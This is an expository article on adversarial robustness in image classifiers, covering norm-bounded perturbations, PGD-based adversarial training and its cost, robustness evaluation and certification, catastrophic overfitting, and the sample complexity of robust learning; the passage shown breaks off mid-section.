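# The costs of adversarial robustness: harder optimisation, more data and lower standard accuracy

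## What adversarial robustness is and how it is trained and measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the correct output when someone deliberately alters its input by a small amount. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier that labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly often mislabels the same photographs after changes too slight for a person to notice. The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such altered inputs during training and fits the model to them.

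Training a robust model takes more computation than standard training, because the altered inputs have to be produced afresh throughout. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) add, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that robust training may also need more data and that it lowers standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust models may also need more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For some learning problems, finding a robust classifier is computationally intractable, meaning that one exists but no efficient algorithm can find it.

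### One altered photograph

In a widely reproduced example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, the photograph showed a panda, and the network classified the altered version as a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent.

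A network's loss measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training ordinarily means computing how the loss changes with each parameter, then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead kept the parameters fixed, computed how the loss changes with each pixel, and changed every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increased the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient computation.

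Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction that raises the total, it rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Shifting each value by 8/255 changes the total by about 96m, as much as switching 96 values from one end of the scale to the other. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size they would typically change the total by less than 2m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

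### The perturbation set and its budget

Robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set Δ, which contains every change δ that the adversary may add to an input. Most research uses a ball, the set of all δ whose size, measured in a chosen norm, is at most a budget ε.

- The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary move every value up or down by at most eight of the 255 steps, all at the same time.
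- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To give a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

At the usual budgets, neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 127/255, which is far above the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

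Researchers choose ε so that the correct label should stay the same for every permitted change. This sets an upper limit on ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Even the customary budgets may sometimes be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) argue that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. Norm balls also leave out rotations, shifts and many other changes that people would ignore, so robustness within a small ball is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

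### Standard error and robust error

Let D be the distribution from which pairs of an input x and its correct label y come, and let f be a classifier with parameters θ. Its two error rates are

$$\text{standard error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f_\theta(x)\neq y\big]$$

$$\text{robust error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{there is a } \delta\in\Delta \text{ with } f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

Standard accuracy is one minus standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Many papers call standard accuracy "clean" or "natural" accuracy. Because the adversary may leave an input unchanged, every ordinary mistake also counts as a robust mistake, so robust error cannot be lower than standard error. The difference between them is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the adversary can alter to cause a mistake.

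### Training against the worst case

Error rates count mistakes, and a count gives no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Training therefore works with the loss L. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, first lets the adversary make each loss as large as the budget permits:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

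The inner maximisation attacks a given network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand the attack. In practice D is unknown, so the average is taken over a training set. Theorists study an idealised version, robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors on that set. Adversarial training approximates this by replacing the error count with a smooth loss and the exact maximum with an imperfect search.

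That search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps each result within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, with step size α, the update is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta^{t},\,y;\,\theta)\Big)$$

The following is one training step with the attack settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, ten steps).

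1. Draw a batch of labelled images, and give each image a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Holding the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back to 8/255 any change that now exceeds it, and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until there have been ten moves.
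5. Compute the loss on the altered images, take its gradient with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters once so that the loss falls.

For example, one pixel value might start, at random, three steps of 1/255 above the original. If the gradient is positive each time, the first move takes it to five above and the second to seven. The third would take it to nine, so the projection returns it to eight. It may later come down again, because the gradient also depends on the other pixels, which have moved too. Once the parameters have changed, the old perturbations are out of date, so the next batch needs new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an iteration of this kind takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

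The fifth operation treats δ as fixed, although the δ that maximises the loss depends on θ, so it is not obvious that the operation lowers the maximum loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for continuously differentiable functions the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction of descent for the whole min-max problem. Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

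Variants of adversarial training differ mainly in the loss they minimise. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the losses on the original and the altered input with equal weight, while Mądry and colleagues trained on the altered inputs alone. Bartoldson and colleagues use TRADES, a loss with an adjustable weight that balances performance on original and altered inputs.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

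Measuring robust accuracy exactly requires checking, for every test image, whether any permitted change alters its label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this problem is NP-hard for norm balls even when the network has a single layer, which means that no known algorithm solves it in manageable time as the problem grows. Evaluators run an attack instead. If the attack finds a harmful perturbation, the model is certainly not robust on that image, but the attack can also miss perturbations that exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

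A PGD attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches one, and rounding can then make it exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore remove the gradient that PGD uses without changing any of the network's decisions. One CIFAR-10 model with a standard accuracy of 81.30% had an accuracy of 79.67% under an improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a more varied set of attacks.

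That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

- a form of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, with cross-entropy as its loss;
- the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of differences between output scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
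- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence.

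RobustBench, a public leaderboard, sets the datasets, norms and budgets, and restricts which kinds of model may enter. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an input. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Even for models that meet these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One model's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%; AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning when Square Attack noticeably outperforms the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign that the gradients are misleading.

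### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verification method proves that no permitted change alters the class. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Exact methods determine whether each input is safe, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had worked on networks beyond moderate size. Conservative methods scale better because they may decline to certify a safe input, so certified accuracy is often well below true robust accuracy. The difficulty is partly theoretical, since *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that exact verification would establish.

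Cohen and colleagues' own method, randomized smoothing, shows what a certificate can look like. It replaces a classifier f by a new classifier g, which outputs the class that f most often assigns to x after the addition of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If f assigns the leading class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then the output of g stays the same for every perturbation of ℓ2 length below

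$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. For a neural network the probabilities have to come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with a high chosen probability and not with certainty. It also applies to g only, and says nothing about f.

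A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified lower bound and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Croce and Hein report very close bounds for one model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and had a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The bounds are usually much further apart on harder image datasets, and RobustBench lists only the upper bounds.

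### The usual datasets and budgets

Most experiments on robust image classification use the same few collections.

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10 | ℓ∞: 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 | 10 | ℓ∞: 8/255; ℓ2: 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 | 100 | ℓ∞: 8/255 |
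| ImageNet | larger colour photographs | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | ℓ∞: 4/255 |

The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. CIFAR-10 is the most widely used of these datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, of which 118 were for CIFAR-10 (98 for the ℓ∞ budget and 20 for the ℓ2 budget), 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half the size of the CIFAR budget, so robust accuracies on ImageNet and CIFAR are not measured against the same adversary.

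## Why robust training is slow and hard to optimise

The inner maximisation accounts for most of the extra computation in adversarial training. The outer minimisation is harder than in ordinary training because the slope of the worst-case loss can change abruptly after a small change in the parameters.

### Counting the passes

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute its output and a backward pass to compute the gradients. An attack of K steps therefore takes K forward and K backward passes, and the parameter update that follows takes one more of each. On this basis, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra processors can handle more images at once, but the steps for each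 image must still run in order.

The rule somewhat overestimates the computation, because some passes take less than others. A backward pass that produces gradients for the parameters takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The attack needs only the gradient for the image, which takes about as much as one forward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues use these figures to calculate a ninefold increase in computation for ten PGD steps with the TRADES loss.

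| Operation | Cost, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, each one forward pass and one image-only backward pass | 20 |
| Output on the original image, which the TRADES attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Outputs on the original and the altered image, for the training loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both outputs, for the parameter gradients | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |
| Ordinary iteration: one forward pass and one full backward pass | 3 |

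Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the original image's output would save one pass. Training on altered images alone would take 2K + 3 passes, counted the same way. For ten steps, that is 23 passes, or 7.7 times as many as ordinary training.

The training times Shafahi and colleagues measured fall between the two counts. Training a large network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD training, or 6.9 times as long. The finer count gives a ratio of 5.7 and the simple rule gives 8. On CIFAR-100, two-step PGD training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

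### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin proved in the 1960s, gives conditions under which the parameter update may treat the perturbation as fixed. Write L(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the perturbation set Δ. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, and that L and its gradient in θ are continuous in θ and δ together. Then the rate at which φ changes when the parameters move in a direction h is

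$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

where Δ*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of L with that perturbation held fixed. A small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

When several perturbations maximise the loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can fail to lower the worst-case loss, because it may raise the loss for another. A one-parameter model from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this. The input is x = 1, the loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), and the adversary may shift x by up to ε, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). At θ = 0 the input has no effect, so every perturbation is a maximiser. The slope of the worst-case loss is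 (1 + ε)/2 just to the right of zero and (1 − ε)/2 just to the left. For ε = 1.2 these are 1.1 and −0.1, so θ = 0 is the minimum. But if the attack returns x = 2.2, the gradient is 1.1, and a gradient descent step moves θ to the left, where the worst-case loss is higher.

PGD also returns only an approximate maximiser. Suppose the true maximiser δ* is unique and the parameter gradient changes by at most C per unit change in the input. The gradient at PGD's answer δ̂ then differs from the correct gradient at δ* by at most C‖δ̂ − δ*‖. As long as this error is shorter than the correct gradient, the step still points downhill. Where the correct gradient is short, as near a smooth minimum, even a small error can reverse the direction. A nearly maximal loss does not guarantee a small error, because two perturbations can produce almost the same loss and lie at opposite ends of the perturbation set.

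Better inner searches improve the trained model, at least slightly. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) trained a small network on MNIST with ten-step PGD, then again with a line search, which starts each step with a large step size and halves it until the loss rises enough. The line search raised accuracy under PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%, and accuracy under an attack that also used the line search from 86.09% to 88.00%. Because the line search needs many additional loss evaluations, they replaced it with a recurrent network of 120 parameters that learns to choose the steps during training.

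### Cheaper inner searches

One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses these gradients to update the parameters to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. It repeats each batch m times in a row so that each image gets several perturbation steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total number of iterations the same. Each new batch starts from the last perturbation of the previous batch.

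With eight repetitions (m = 8), CIFAR-10 training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The model had a standard accuracy of 85.96% and a robust accuracy of 46.33% under PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training gave a standard accuracy of 87.25% and a robust accuracy of 45.53%. Fewer repetitions favoured standard accuracy. With m = 2, it rose to 91.45%, while robust accuracy fell to 33.41%. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a robust ImageNet model in two days on four graphics processors, while earlier projects had used 53 and 128.

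Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the fast gradient sign method, which most researchers had dismissed because models trained with it failed against PGD. They changed the starting point to a random perturbation within the budget. From there, the method takes one large step and cuts the result back to the budget. It needs separate backward passes for the image and the parameters, so an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. The following results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. All six runs use reduced-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls.

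| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, starting from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

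In Wong and colleagues' experiments, seven-step PGD training did more than four points better than the best single-step run, although they conclude that single-step training is as effective, which is true when it is compared with the 45.80% published for the original PGD model. Most of the time they saved came from changes other than the single step. The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. The learning-rate schedule, faster arithmetic and a different network cut this to 69 minutes, and the single step then cut it to 12. Their epoch times isolate the time the attack adds. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with the free method, 25.4 with one step and 104.9 with seven, or ratios of 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, which is close to the K + 1 rule.

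On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the single-step method took 12.1 hours, compared with 52.2 for free training. Its robust accuracy was 30.18%, compared with 31.08% for free training, but its standard accuracy was five points lower, at 55.45%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero, even on the training images, while the model still resists the single-step attack used to train it. Wong and colleagues recovered some robustness by monitoring PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training when it dropped. The two failed runs then ended with 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD, but standard accuracy was only about 71%.

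If the loss were linear across the perturbation set, one full-sized step would find the exact maximum. When the loss is curved, the gradient at the starting point can lead to a harmless perturbation while a dangerous one lies in another direction. Single-step training can therefore reach a low training loss either because the model resists every permitted perturbation or because its loss surface curves so that the single step misses the dangerous ones. The training loss does not distinguish between these cases. PGD training is less exposed to this problem because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

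Wong and colleagues suspected that the altered images have to cover the whole perturbation set. A step from zero changes each value by exactly ε up or down, so the model is never trained on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this account and argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A short calculation shows that this fits the table above. With a random start, a step of 8/255 gives a perturbation with a root-mean-square length of 82% of the maximum, and a step of 10/255 gives 89%. The two runs that collapsed used a step of 16/255 from a random start and a step of 8/255 from zero, both of which always reach the maximum. A random start is still not a complete remedy. At a budget of 16/255, the same paper reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD for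 single-step training with a random start, and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

Later work looked for early signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images on which the single step lowers the loss it should raise. A few appear before the collapse. The thesis adds a penalty on how these examples vary, and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting with negligible extra computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm in which the method takes its single step, which requires 1.02 times the computation of plain single-step training. Combined with a noisy start and a term that keeps the model's outputs consistent, this method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10,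 within half a percentage point of the best single-step methods.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, with the plain single-step method and saved it every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. In finer recordings, this cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which agrees with the thesis's early abnormal examples.

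Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but after the collapse robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust ones. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout. This may be partly because the average covers about 2,000 updates, while the collapse takes about 75 batches.

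Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a threshold. He applied it to a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on original and altered images. Half of this method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and no runs collapsed with it. With the reset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is 0.25 points above multi-step training, with about half the computation. But the reset fails for the plain single-step method, on which Pan measured the drift. He attributes this to a steady bias in that method's drift, which eventually carries the average along. A flat training loss explains why the weights do not return, but in the plain method something must also drive them away.

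### A linear case in which training fails completely

The outer problem can be difficult even when the inner one has an exact solution. Take a linear classifier with weights w, labels y = ±1, and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). An ℓ∞ adversary can lower y w·x by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big)$$

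At w = 0 the model gives each class probability one half for every input, so the loss is always log 2. Let m be the largest entry of |E[yx]|, which measures how strongly the single most informative input value goes with the label on average. If ε is at least m, no other weights give a lower expected loss.

1. Write U = −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁. Because log(1 + exp(u)) is convex in u, Jensen's inequality gives E[log(1 + exp(U))] ≥ log(1 + exp(E[U])).
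2. The expectation of U is −w·E[yx] + ε‖w‖₁. Since w·E[yx] is at most m‖w‖₁, this expectation is at least (ε − m)‖w‖₁.
3. If ε ≥ m, that quantity is never negative, so the expected loss is at least log 2 for every w, and w = 0 attains it.

The threshold is exact because, if ε < m, putting a small weight of the right sign on the most informative value reduces the expected loss at an initial rate of (m − ε)/2, so w = 0 is no longer the minimum.

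This can happen even though a good robust classifier exists. Suppose the input is a single number, and yx equals 0.1 for 90% of examples and −0.8 for the other 10%, so E[yx] = 0.01. Ordinary training would find a positive weight, which classifies 90% of examples correctly and withstands shifts of up to 0.1 on all of them. But at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst-case logistic loss has its minimum at w = 0. The large losses on the misclassified 10%, together with the loss the perturbation adds to every example, outweigh the gains on the rest. The failure comes from the smooth loss that replaces the error count, unlike in the problems covered in a later section, where no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier.

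Liu and colleagues prove a related result for linear models with three or more classes: zero weights are optimal when the perturbation budget is large enough. These proofs rely on convexity, which neural networks lack. But neural networks are usually initialised with parameters close to zero, so training starts in the region where the linear analysis predicts that optimisation is difficult.

### The loss landscape of neural networks

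Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with budgets up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the starting losses were nearly equal. For randomly drawn parameters they averaged 2.3034 with no adversary and 2.3071 at 8/255, both close to 2.3026, the loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. Over the first 2,000 updates, models trained with larger budgets had shorter gradients, their parameters moved away from the initial values more slowly, and their robust training error took longer to fall. In narrow networks with large budgets, training sometimes failed altogether, because every unit in some layer became inactive and the network's output no longer depended on its input.

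The end of training showed the reverse pattern. Over the last 2,000 updates the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training, but it grew with the budget in adversarial training, and the parameters kept bouncing around. Liu and colleagues trace this to gradient scattering. Suppose that the ordinary loss is smooth, that its parameter gradient changes by at most A for each unit of change in the parameters, and that it changes by at most C for each unit of change in the input. The gradients of the worst-case loss at two parameter settings then satisfy

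$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon C$$

Only the first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other. The second remains because a tiny change in the parameters can make a quite different perturbation the worst one, at a distance of up to 2ε from the previous one. In the one-parameter example above, the slope jumps by exactly ε at θ = 0.

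Liu and colleagues use this inequality to show that, after enough updates with a suitable constant step size, the probability of a gradient longer than γεC is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4) for any γ of at least 2. The bound is one third for γ = 4 and about 5% for γ = 10. Because this is only an upper bound, it is consistent with persistent large gradients but doesn't prove that they occur. The evidence that they do is the measurement over the last 2,000 updates.

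They also tested directly whether the worst perturbations change abruptly. They moved a trained model's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found at the two points. The perturbations stayed very similar and robust error did not change along a random direction, but the perturbations differed much more and robust error rose sharply along the direction in which the loss curves most.

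The minima were also sharper, meaning that the loss rises faster as the parameters move away from them. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness with the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and found that these increased with the budget. One can usually connect two separately trained ordinary models by a curved path through parameter space along which the loss stays low, but with larger budgets the best paths they found passed through regions of higher loss.

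### A proof that larger budgets sharpen the minimum

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, prove a version of the sharpness result for a linear model and an ℓ2 budget. They show that the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum are proportional to the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the weight vector. They scale the weights to the same length before comparing models, because rescaling alone can make any minimum look sharper or flatter. Under this comparison, a larger perturbation gives a sharper minimum.

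The theorem assumes that the gradient is zero for every training example separately, which is a severe restriction. For weights of finite length, it holds only if yx is the same vector for all examples, and if the perturbation is as long as the input itself. Differentiating the worst-case loss without this assumption shows how much of the argument survives. With s for the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under attack, and v = −yx + εw/‖w‖, the Hessian for one example is

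$$s(1-s)\,vv^{\top}+\frac{s\,\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\Big(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\|w\|^2}\Big)$$

The second term is absent in ordinary training, and it grows with ε for fixed weights and fixed s. It causes the sharpness in Yamada and colleagues' theorem. But training with a different ε also changes s and the direction of w, so the formula alone does not show that the new minimum must be sharper.

Liu and colleagues avoid this complication with a theorem that holds the weights fixed and raises only the budget. If the data remain linearly separable under attack, curvature increases in every direction, because the attack moves each example closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss bends most. Yamada and colleagues also found sharper minima at larger budgets in experiments, including with ResNet-18. In ResNet-18, the gap between training and test performance widened too, which links sharpness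 to robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget slows the start of training, the developer can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues increase the budget ε from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve, then hold it constant at the target. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the linear schedule reached the target of 8/255 halfway through the schedule period. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget. The schedules also trained networks that were too narrow to converge under a constant budget. Gradually raising the learning rate did not bring the same benefit.

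Their full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, restarts the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of 200. It saves a model at the end of each period, and the three models then classify together. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured under an automatically tuned PGD attack with 100 steps, show how much each part contributes.

| Learning rate and final classifier | Budget during training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
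|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts, one model | constant | 81.38% | 43.40% |
| No restarts, one model | cosine | 81.57% | 44.23% |
| Restarts, three models together | constant | 79.00% | 49.02% |
| Restarts, three models together | cosine | 80.10% | 49.46% |

The budget schedule adds less than one point of robust accuracy in either setting, while the restarts and the three-model vote add more than five. The vote needs no extra training, but it triples the computation for each classification. For VGG, an older type of network, the cosine schedule without restarts raised standard accuracy from 71.75% to 74.94% and left robust accuracy under this attack almost unchanged. The schedules therefore seem most useful where training is fragile, with large budgets or narrow networks.

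### Which difficulties persist

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 recipe is closer to current practice than these experiments. It trains WideResNets, residual networks with many channels per layer, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate that rises and falls, and a running average of the weights. They reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, so slow escape from the initial parameters does not prevent training at the usual budget. Tuning still matters, because their preferred learning rate fell from 0.3 for datasets of up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million.

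Their networks also use SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of the more common ReLU, which has a kink at zero. This meets one of the conditions of Danskin's theorem that ReLU networks violate. The gradient still jumps when a different perturbation becomes the worst one, because those jumps come from the maximisation, not the network. Their size in a modern WideResNet is uncertain, since Liu and colleagues measured them in LeNet and ResNet-18.

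The computation needed for the inner search has changed least. Bartoldson and colleagues still used ten PGD steps per batch, so every iteration carried the ninefold overhead (a later section describes the total computation of their runs). Single-step training has come close to matching multi-step training in ResNet-18 at 8/255, but it still needs safeguards against collapse to be reliable. Research on single-step training still treats this collapse as the main obstacle. For example, *SORA* (2026) proposes a new fast attack for training and includes plain single-step training as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome collapse.

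## How many more training examples robustness requires in theory

Even when adversarial training makes a network robust on its training images, the network may not be robust on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack. On test images, its standard accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. They suspected the training set was too small for robust learning, and compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an adversary.

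The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on what the learner knows about the data. For some simple families of distributions, robust learning provably needs many more examples than standard learning. When a guarantee must hold for every distribution, robustness raises the required number by at most a constant factor, according to proofs in two preprints from 2026.

### Two Gaussian classes

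Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model has two equally likely classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The positive class has an unknown mean vector θ* with d entries, and the negative class has the mean −θ*. Each input is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), which can be far larger than the signal in any single entry.

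In this model, one labelled example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, w = yx, as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, σ = 4, and every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. A single entry of a new input then indicates the correct class only 60% of the time. But the classifier uses a weighted sum of all 3,072 entries, and with a typical training example its standard error is about 0.04%.

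Robust learning against an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε takes more examples. With the noise at the top of its range, and for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the required number n satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

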